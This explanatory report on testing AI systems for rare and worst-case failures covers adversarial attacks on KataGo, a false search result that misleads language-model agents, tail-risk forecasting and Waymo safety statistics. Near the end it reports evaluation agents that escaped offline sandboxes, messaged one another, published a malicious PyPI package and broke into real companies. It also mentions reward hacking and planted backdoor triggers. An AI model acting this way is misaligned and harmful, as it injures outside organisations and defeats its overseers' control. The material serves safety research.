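According to its website, KataGo has played more than 95 million training games since November 2020, and nearly all of them could in principle have revealed the weakness. But self-play samples the positions that KataGo tends to reach, and a program that never tries to trap a ring of stones gets little practice at defending one.

### Defences that the next adversary beat

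In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. Against a network from May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, although the network used only 32 visits per move. With 95% confidence, this result means that the adversary wins less than 5.8% of the time. The limit applies only to that version of the adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against defended networks, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

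Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Practice on known attacks.** They attacked later KataGo networks, which had practised on many more cyclic positions.
- **Repeated rounds.** They trained KataGo against an adversary, retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

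None of the defences withstood a newly trained adversary. The table shows how often cyclic adversaries won, including in the earlier results from Wang and colleagues.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on known attacks | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
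| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a new attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo's training had focused on rings.

The nine-round network won most games against the earlier adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate networks. It used less than 5% of the defended network's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The defence made attacks require more computing power but did not prevent them.

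The researchers conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding it. In the nine-round procedure, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing power as the defending side. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help.

Developers who test the safeguards of language models have a similar problem. A published collection of attacks is fixed, so a model can learn to resist every attack in it and still be vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

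KataGo has kept improving, and a very strong network announced on its website in April 2026 is now the highest-rated one with enough games for a confident rating. These ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share and none of them exploits. KataGo also played a match in 2026 against Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers gave Shin two extra stones and more time because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Neither the ratings nor the match tested the new networks against a freshly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues' tests end with the network from May 2024, so whether the current ones would survive such an attack remains unknown.

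### One false article in the search results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) compared language models in an ordinary and a hostile version of the same environment. They built four small imitation internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about fictional laws, companies and events. They removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching, which left 587. Each model attempted each question ten times in both versions, and could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds.

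In the hostile version, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the results of the model's first search and changed nothing else. One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that does not exist and calls the correct figure a common mistake.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, one false article on top |
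|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The prompt told the models to be sceptical and to compare several sources, but they hardly searched more in the hostile version than in the ordinary one. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and readings per question, compared with 6.45 in the ordinary version. People who used the same search tool on a sample of 50 questions scored 98% in the ordinary version and 93% in the hostile one, so the questions were answerable even with the false article present.

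GPT-5's failure rate rose from 35% to 82% on the same questions. An evaluator with only the ordinary score would have had no reason to expect this. But 82% is an average over many questions under a single simple attack. Shah and Ozgur did not tailor the false article to each model or keep trying until the model failed, so a determined attacker could probably cause more failures. GPT-5 was the newest model they tested, and newer ones may resist this attack better. Shah and Ozgur also used one plain prompt for every model, so the results are weak evidence about products with extra checks built in.

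### Questions that earlier models missed

Another way to make a test harder is to build a benchmark from questions that some model has answered wrongly. Suppose that stronger models still score close to 100% on it.

Those high scores would resemble KataGo's success against the original cyclic adversary. A question that one model got wrong shows a weakness of that model, but a stronger or later model may answer it easily. The collection gives little information about the strongest models' weaknesses unless somebody searches for new failures on those models.

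An evaluator could also require a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question. If a model scores 97% on a single try but only 86% under this rule, at least 11% of the questions must have produced both right and wrong answers, and many of these count as correct on a single try. A drop of this size does not require any especially hard questions, because a model that is right 97% of the time on every question, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row on 86% of them.

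The stricter score is closer to the worst case than the score from a single try, but a few tries and variants can still miss an input on which the model always fails.

### Items that a model passes half the time

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, May 2026) proposes a test that aims between the average and worst case. The method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, looks for items that a given model passes about half the time, to avoid scores that bunch together near 100%. In the paper's example, two models scored 91.3% and 90.4% on one science benchmark but differed by more than 20 points on a harder version.

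The method relies on the Rasch model from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each item a difficulty β, and the probability that the model passes the item is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a one-half probability of passing. If the model passes an item with probability p, one attempt gives p(1 − p) units of statistical information about its ability, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A tester would need about 25 items that the model passes 99% of the time to learn as much as from one item it passes half the time.

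Wang, Yu and Zhang first estimated the difficulty of a bank of items from the answers of nine reference models, with 40 attempts by each model at each item. The items cover refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. A new model takes items from this bank. If it is too strong or too weak for them, a search program creates new ones:

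1. Choose a basic request and add between zero and a few complications, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection.
2. Measure the model's pass rate p̂ on the result.
3. Give the item a reward of 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|, which is 1 at a pass rate of one half and 0 at a pass rate of 0% or 100%.
4. Use the reward to choose the next combination, adding complications if the item was too easy and removing them if it was too hard.

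The nine reference models then attempt the new items, which places the items on the existing scale. The search needs only the target model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

Searching for items that a model passes about half the time allows precise comparisons between models, even when both would score near 100% on an ordinary benchmark. It does not measure the failure rate, because the pass rate on items selected to be near 50% is unrelated to how often users encounter a failure. It also misses the worst case, because the search gets no reward for an item that the model always fails and so moves away from such inputs. Each item it keeps shows that the model fails on some input about half the time, but the search tries to find such items for strong and weak models alike.

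Ranking models on a single scale also assumes that a stronger model is more likely to pass every item. This fails in Go, where KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the cyclic adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single ranking fits all three results. Llama 3.3's answers to pigeonhole formulas were similarly hard to place, because renaming the variables changed its accuracy even though the logic stayed the same. A model's position on the Rasch scale would not predict either kind of failure.

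### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Finding a failure can give a lower bound on a model's worst-case failure rate, but not an upper bound. Suppose a search finds an input, and the model fails on it in 9 of 10 fresh attempts. The tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on this input at least 61% of the time. The worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the rate on this input, however the tester found it.

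A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. In the nine-round experiment on KataGo, the adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against their opponents. The adversary from round nine beat those same networks, and Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Without the round-nine result, an evaluator might have concluded that KataGo was becoming robust.

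Kaur offers a way to calculate how much such a result is worth. Let q₁ be the probability that a search procedure finds a failure when the model has an elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it finds one when the risk is acceptable. The information from one search that finds nothing is

|log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))|

and the unit is the bit. Each bit halves the odds that the model has the elevated risk, provided q₁ is larger than q₀. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, which gives 3.17 bits. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the elevated risk at 10%.

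| Procedure that found nothing | q₁ per trial | q₀ per trial | Trials | Bits | Odds of elevated risk divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| Discriminating search | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 | 9 |
| Discriminating search | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 9.51 | 729 |
| Undiscriminating search | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| Search that works equally well on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | any | 0 | 1 |

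At the rates in the first row, about 4,400 random prompts provide as much evidence as one discriminating search. Five undiscriminating searches together provide less evidence than one discriminating search. Red-teamers often report only an attack success rate, which corresponds to q₁. Without q₀, a reader cannot tell a search that detects dangerous models from one that succeeds against nearly every model. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations, not as estimates for any published procedure.

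The calculation depends on what counts as a trial. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each chosen in response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first. Counting each message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

When the question is whether any allowed input makes the model fail, q₀ is close to zero because nobody can reproduce a failure that does not exist, so the value of a clean result depends almost entirely on q₁. For the model with one bad input among 1,048,576, ten thousand random queries have a 0.95% chance of finding that input, so a clean result provides about 0.014 bits of evidence. A clean result from a search that would find it 90% of the time provides 3.32 bits, about 240 times as much.

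To measure q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem. The evaluator runs the search on this model repeatedly and counts the successes. Ten successes in ten independent searches give 95% confidence that q₁ is at least 74%. Using this lower bound and q₀ = 0.1, one clean search of the target model gives 1.8 bits of evidence and divides the odds that it has the problem by about 3.5. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their searches succeed on them. The measured q₁ can also be too high if the target model detects that it is being tested.

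KataGo shows how a positive control can mislead. Suppose an evaluator had used the original cyclic adversary as the search procedure and the undefended KataGo as the positive control. The adversary wins 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, so it would have looked like an excellent detector, but that rate measured how well it found a flaw it had trained on. It won none of 50 games against the network from May 2023, and the evaluator would have concluded that the weakness was gone. That network still had the weakness in a slightly different form, which this adversary could not exploit.

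A better control would contain a flaw that the searchers have not seen. One team could plant a hidden behaviour in a model, as Anthropic did in its sleeper agents experiment, and ask another team to find it without telling them the trigger. Even then, q₁ would apply only to flaws about as easy to find as the planted one.

### Whether the failures that searches find matter

A common objection to adversarial testing is that the failures it finds are unrepresentative. A searcher chooses inputs because they make the model fail, so the failure rate in the search is much higher than the rate users would encounter. Almost nobody plays Go like the cyclic adversary, and a professional who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games may never encounter a problem.

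The objection is right about failure rates. If a model fails on half the items an adversarial search selects, users won't necessarily see it fail half the time. But when the distribution of instances is known, a tester can correct for the selection with importance sampling, a standard technique that Uesato and colleagues used.

Suppose 1% of starting conditions are risky, the agent fails in 1% of episodes that begin from one, and it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester draws starting conditions at random, keeps every risky one, and keeps only one in a hundred of the others. This keeps about 2% of the draws, and half of those are risky, so the agent fails about once in 200 tests. Multiplying 1 in 200 by 2% gives the true rate, 1 in 10,000. In general, a failure gets more weight in the estimate if its starting condition had a low chance of being kept.

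With this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. For the driving agent, the method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. They also compared 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The agent chosen using the method's estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

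The estimate is correct on average as long as the filter gives every failing condition some chance of being kept. But if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as nearly safe, the tester will seldom try it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues reduced this risk by having the predictor for the humanoid give higher probabilities to conditions unlike those in its training data.

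If the question is whether any input makes a model fail, one failing input is enough to answer it, even if that input is unrepresentative. An attacker can also make a rare input common. The Go expert who learned the cyclic attack could use it in every game, and anyone who can push a false article to the top of search results can do so for everyone who searches for that topic.

Importance sampling is difficult to apply to a public chatbot because the weights depend on how likely each prompt is in real use, which nobody knows. A search can show that a chatbot fails on a particular prompt, but it cannot by itself establish how often the chatbot fails.

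## Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Neither a random sample without failures nor an adversarial search predicts how often a service will fail when it grows from a thousand queries to a hundred million. One reason is that a test usually records only whether each answer was acceptable. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 sampled queries without a failure. The first had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on any of them, while the second had a 1% chance of failing on several. The rule of three gives both models the same upper limit of 0.3% on their failure rate, although the second came much closer to failing.

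### Measuring near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Here p describes a single query rather than a whole distribution.

Measuring a p of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers to the same query. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues avoid this by choosing one exact answer in advance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a single pass through the model gives the probability of each token in that answer, and multiplying these gives the answer's exact probability. If an answer has five tokens and the model gives each a 10% chance, p is 1 in 100,000. This method ignores other wordings of the same answer, so it understates the risk.

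They then define three measures of risk for n queries:

- The worst-query risk is the largest p among them.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk, which answers the exposure question, is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. It can be high even when every single query looks safe.

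### Extending a straight line

The largest p in a test of 1,000 queries is probably smaller than the largest p in 100,000 queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues forecast how much the largest p will grow with more queries using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest values in large samples. Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the worst flood in 500 years from 50 years of river levels.

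The forecast has four steps:

1. Convert each query's p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it spreads out probabilities that would otherwise all sit near zero.
2. Rank the scores. The tenth highest of 1,000 scores is one that about 1% of queries reach.
3. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score for the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line by least squares.
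4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk for n queries.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. The tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, is straight on this plot. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect a Gumbel tail here. They compare drawing more queries to training a model for longer, which tends to reduce its errors along a similar curve.

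Suppose the top 1% of queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a fall of one third. A straight line means that it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. (The real method fits ten points, not two.)

| Number of queries | −ln p | Score ψ | Forecast of the largest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (measured) |
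| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would have shown no failure at least 99.8% of the time. Yet the forecast is that at least one of 100,000 users will send a query that fails about once in 60 tries. The same line reaches a p of 50% at about one query in 2.4 billion, which is the behaviour frequency.

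Small errors in the measured values can change the forecast greatly. If the top 0.1% had a p of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, −ln p would shrink by only a sixth with each tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03%, about fifty times lower. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

### How the forecasts did

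Jones and colleagues generated large pools of queries and split them into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so that they could check each forecast against the truth. As a baseline, which they call the log-normal method, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

On attempts to get harmful information out of four Claude models, the straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, and underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

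The researchers also tested for power-seeking and similar behaviour. They had a model write about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions with which a company sets up a chatbot for a particular job, such as assisting with international trade law. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions under each prompt. In one question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or write new ones that reshape how the agency governs. Choosing to write new policies counts as power-seeking, and p is the probability that the model makes that choice.

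Across 107 questions about a model seeking power, preserving itself and copying itself elsewhere, the straight-line forecasts of the largest p were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The straight-line forecasts were too low about 24% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts about 90% of the time. The straight-line method's advantage shrank in the hardest and most useful cases, where no system prompt in the evaluation set took p above one half. Its average error there was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. The two methods did about equally well at forecasting a single score that combined the answers to ten questions.

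These tests show that the method can work over two or three orders of magnitude. They do not reach the scale of a popular chatbot, because a forecast for a billion queries is hard to check. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it would do when it can act.

### Where the line breaks

According to Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the extrapolation assumes that the tail stays straight up to the size of the deployment and that the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the highest scores in use.

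Suppose the second condition fails because the model in the worked example also responds to a code phrase, which appears in 1 query in 50,000 and always produces the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries misses the phrase 98% of the time. When it does, the ten highest scores are the same as they would be without the phrase, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 1.7%. But those 100,000 queries will include the phrase 86% of the time, and the largest p will then be 100%.

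Extrapolation works when the risky queries in the test and the riskier ones outside it lie on a continuum, such as more and more persuasive versions of one request. A trigger like a password may have no such continuum. A query with one wrong letter can score the same as an unrelated query, so the test scores show no trend leading to the trigger. Hidden triggers that a dishonest developer could plant are an extreme case.

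Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' chatbot messages that are labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection. The score measured how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. They drew the test and deployment sets at random from the same messages, so the two did not differ systematically. The forecast was still too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

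This is the opposite of the bias that Jones and colleagues found, and the queries may explain the difference. Their harmful requests for each topic all came from one generating prompt, so they probably resembled one another. Messages from real users are more varied, and a rare kind of message can be riskier than anything in a small test. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* makes the related point that the pattern in Jones's data may reflect the mix of prompts more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation.

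Chance alone pushes the forecast in the other direction. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 query in 1,000 reaches. On a logarithmic scale, that score is on average rarer than this, so the line climbs too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that a different way of assigning ranks removes this bias but not the random scatter.

They also propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the first to forecast failures in the second, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. About 3 in every 935 prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model, so a random test of 44 prompts missed all of them about 87% of the time.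 The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. This happened in an early version of Schwarzer and Niekum's training, which raised the highest probability of a leak on new prompts from about 11% to over 50%. They then blocked changes that would raise a risk score. Their method still needs a large set of scored prompts for training, including some of the rare kind, so it does not help with a trigger that nobody has thought of.

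### When users differ from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the tests in the password experiment only from the mildest type of attack, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail.

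A developer can reduce the mismatch by testing on past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Across three releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured.

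The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward a model receives in training. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from a change in what people asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

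That is encouraging for the shared-distribution assumption, at least for ordinary ChatGPT users between consecutive releases. It is less informative about the tail, because direct counting is less precise for rare behaviours. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, although they did better for most behaviours whose rates changed by at least half.

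Past conversations are a poor guide to how a model will behave with users who adapt. An attacker can see which query came closest to working and send variations of it, which shifts the distribution of queries towards those most likely to cause a failure. Sometimes repeating the same query is enough. A query that works 0.01% of the time has an even chance of working at least once in about 7,000 attempts.

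### Better estimates for a single query

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model produces one fixed sentence, which can be far from the probability that it gives any harmful answer at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of any harmful answer directly with importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They then sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

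If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, and the original model is 3,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the estimate of p is 0.3/3,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need tens of thousands of answers to measure such a low rate well. In tests on open models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The same study shows that testing a single answer to each request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

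Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed p enormously. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% after another model rephrased it. Brute-force sampling with 10,000 answers is enough to check the 19%, but not to confirm an estimate as low as one in a million. A developer who measures p for one wording therefore learns little about p when another user words the same request differently.

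Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, which stood in for deployment, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both sets, and the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. The method also requires the model's weights, which outsiders seldom have.

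*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses the original model instead of the modified one. The method pauses the model partway through writing many answers, groups the unfinished answers, and devotes more computation to groups that look likely to lead to the rare behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies unusual answers from an unmodified model. Angell and colleagues describe that model as a small one trained on children's stories.

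### Estimating from a model's internals

A different question is how likely a random input is to trigger a rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed it before Jones and colleagues did, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied small models that always chose the highest-scoring token. Given an exact description of the input distribution, they tried to estimate the probability that a model outputs a particular token, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton were interested in worst-case performance, because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common.

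Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. One searches for inputs that produce the target token and corrects for the search with importance weights. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding such an input. Its most successful version runs the model on random inputs and records the activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into a part that pushes towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 10,000 real inputs into 100 million artificial combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the token.

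Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input and returns an estimate of exactly zero. The combination method treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate.

Their alternative breaks the rare event into steps. The program starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter cut-off. If each step keeps one in ten, nine steps reach a probability of one in a billion, and no single step has to measure anything rarer than 10%. On models with one and four layers, this method beat the combination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the combination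 method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

Both methods depend on how well the recorded activations represent the ones that matter. They could miss a trigger that produces activations unlike any in the sample, just as the straight-line forecast does.

The Alignment Research Center has since tried to drop sampling altogether. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. In the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a program calculates the distribution of a network's output from its weights, layer by layer. With about as much computation as N random samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The networks were simple and untrained, with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than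 sampling* (2026) mentions a broad conjecture that a method of this kind can match any other way of estimating, but it is unknown whether that holds for a trained language model.

### Estimating from outputs alone

People who can only send queries to a model can also approach a rare event in steps. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for answers of 20,000 tokens or more, which waste computing power. They turned lists of random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, sent 1,000 of these strings to a model, kept the 100 that produced the longest answers, and generated new strings near those.

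The researchers estimated the probability of such an answer at 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, using 3,700 queries. The same number of random samples would have produced about one such answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%. The researchers found that repeated runs agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

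Eshra and colleagues draw their random strings from a small language model's vocabulary, and using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability fell from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues say the figures can be used to compare models on a common test but do not predict how often users will see the behaviour.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to school arithmetic problems, with about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on particular values. In a problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The method samples some versions, identifies which values go with wrong answers, and draws those values more often. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling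 to estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

The clusters were easy to find because each value turned up often in random versions of the problem. The program updates its sampling distribution only from failures, so if a batch contains none, it draws the next batch from the same distribution. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to support an estimate.

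## What records of real use show

Once a system is in use, its operator can count its failures directly, in a sample far larger than any test. Driverless cars have one of the best records, because companies log every mile and must report crashes. A 2016 calculation gives the number of miles needed to demonstrate their safety.

### The driving calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as one test and a death as a failure, the rule of three gives

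3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same distance for 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. That distance assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles.

Fortune (2016) quotes Paddock as saying that the most any developer had then logged was about 1.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would only have shown that the death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, or 211 times the human rate. Measuring the rate to within 20% for a fleet as safe as human drivers would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before the cars' general release.

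Ten years later, one company is close to the first of these distances. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, published data on more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March 2026. Even with no deaths, 220 million miles would give a limit of about 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate. At the 4 million miles a week reported in Waymo's previous update, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in early July.

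The evidence on injuries is much stronger because serious crashes are more common than deaths. Waymo reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about 50 expected and 3 actual. If the human figure is exact, the reduction could be between 82% and 99% after allowing for chance variation in a count of three, so luck cannot explain the result. Crashes in which an airbag opened and crashes with any reported injury were both 82% lower.

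The data come from a company with an interest in the outcome, but the company reports crashes to federal authorities, and according to Quartz (2026), the research has passed peer review.

### Situations the miles leave out

These figures describe the average crash rate on the roads the cars used, with the software they were running. According to Quartz, the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used also covers motorways and country roads, so even 275 million miles in cities without a death would not be directly comparable with it.

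Waymo's record is also uneven across cities, with 80.6 million miles in Phoenix and only 5.4 million in Atlanta. If Atlanta's drivers have serious crashes at the average rate for the areas Waymo serves, a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 30% chance of driving those 5.4 million miles without a serious crash.

A total over several years also mixes software versions. Suppose a company replaced its software every ten weeks and drove 4 million miles a week. Each version would cover 40 million miles. If there were no deaths in those miles, the limit for that version alone would be 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. To apply the full record to the newest version, an evaluator must assume that the update did not make the cars less safe.

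Rare situations may not have come up. One that arises on average once in 500 million miles had a 64% chance of not occurring in the first 220 million, so the problem could go unseen even if the cars would fail every time. Ordinary driving is even weaker evidence of how the cars handle deliberate interference, such as a road sign altered so that they misread it.

Some failures occur but never reach the statistics. The Verge Today describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Companies must report collisions, but that requirement doesn't cover a blocked ambulance.

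### Tests that reached real systems

Most failures of a language model are less visible than a crash, so developers have to search its transcripts to find them. In the summer of 2026, several developers did this after models under test broke into other organisations' computers.

In the first case, OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately and offline exploited a server that supplied software packages, then used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

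Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents among 141,006 runs. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic added a fourth, which it found in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models:

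- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
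- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so did not work, and the model went on to enter another organisation's machine.

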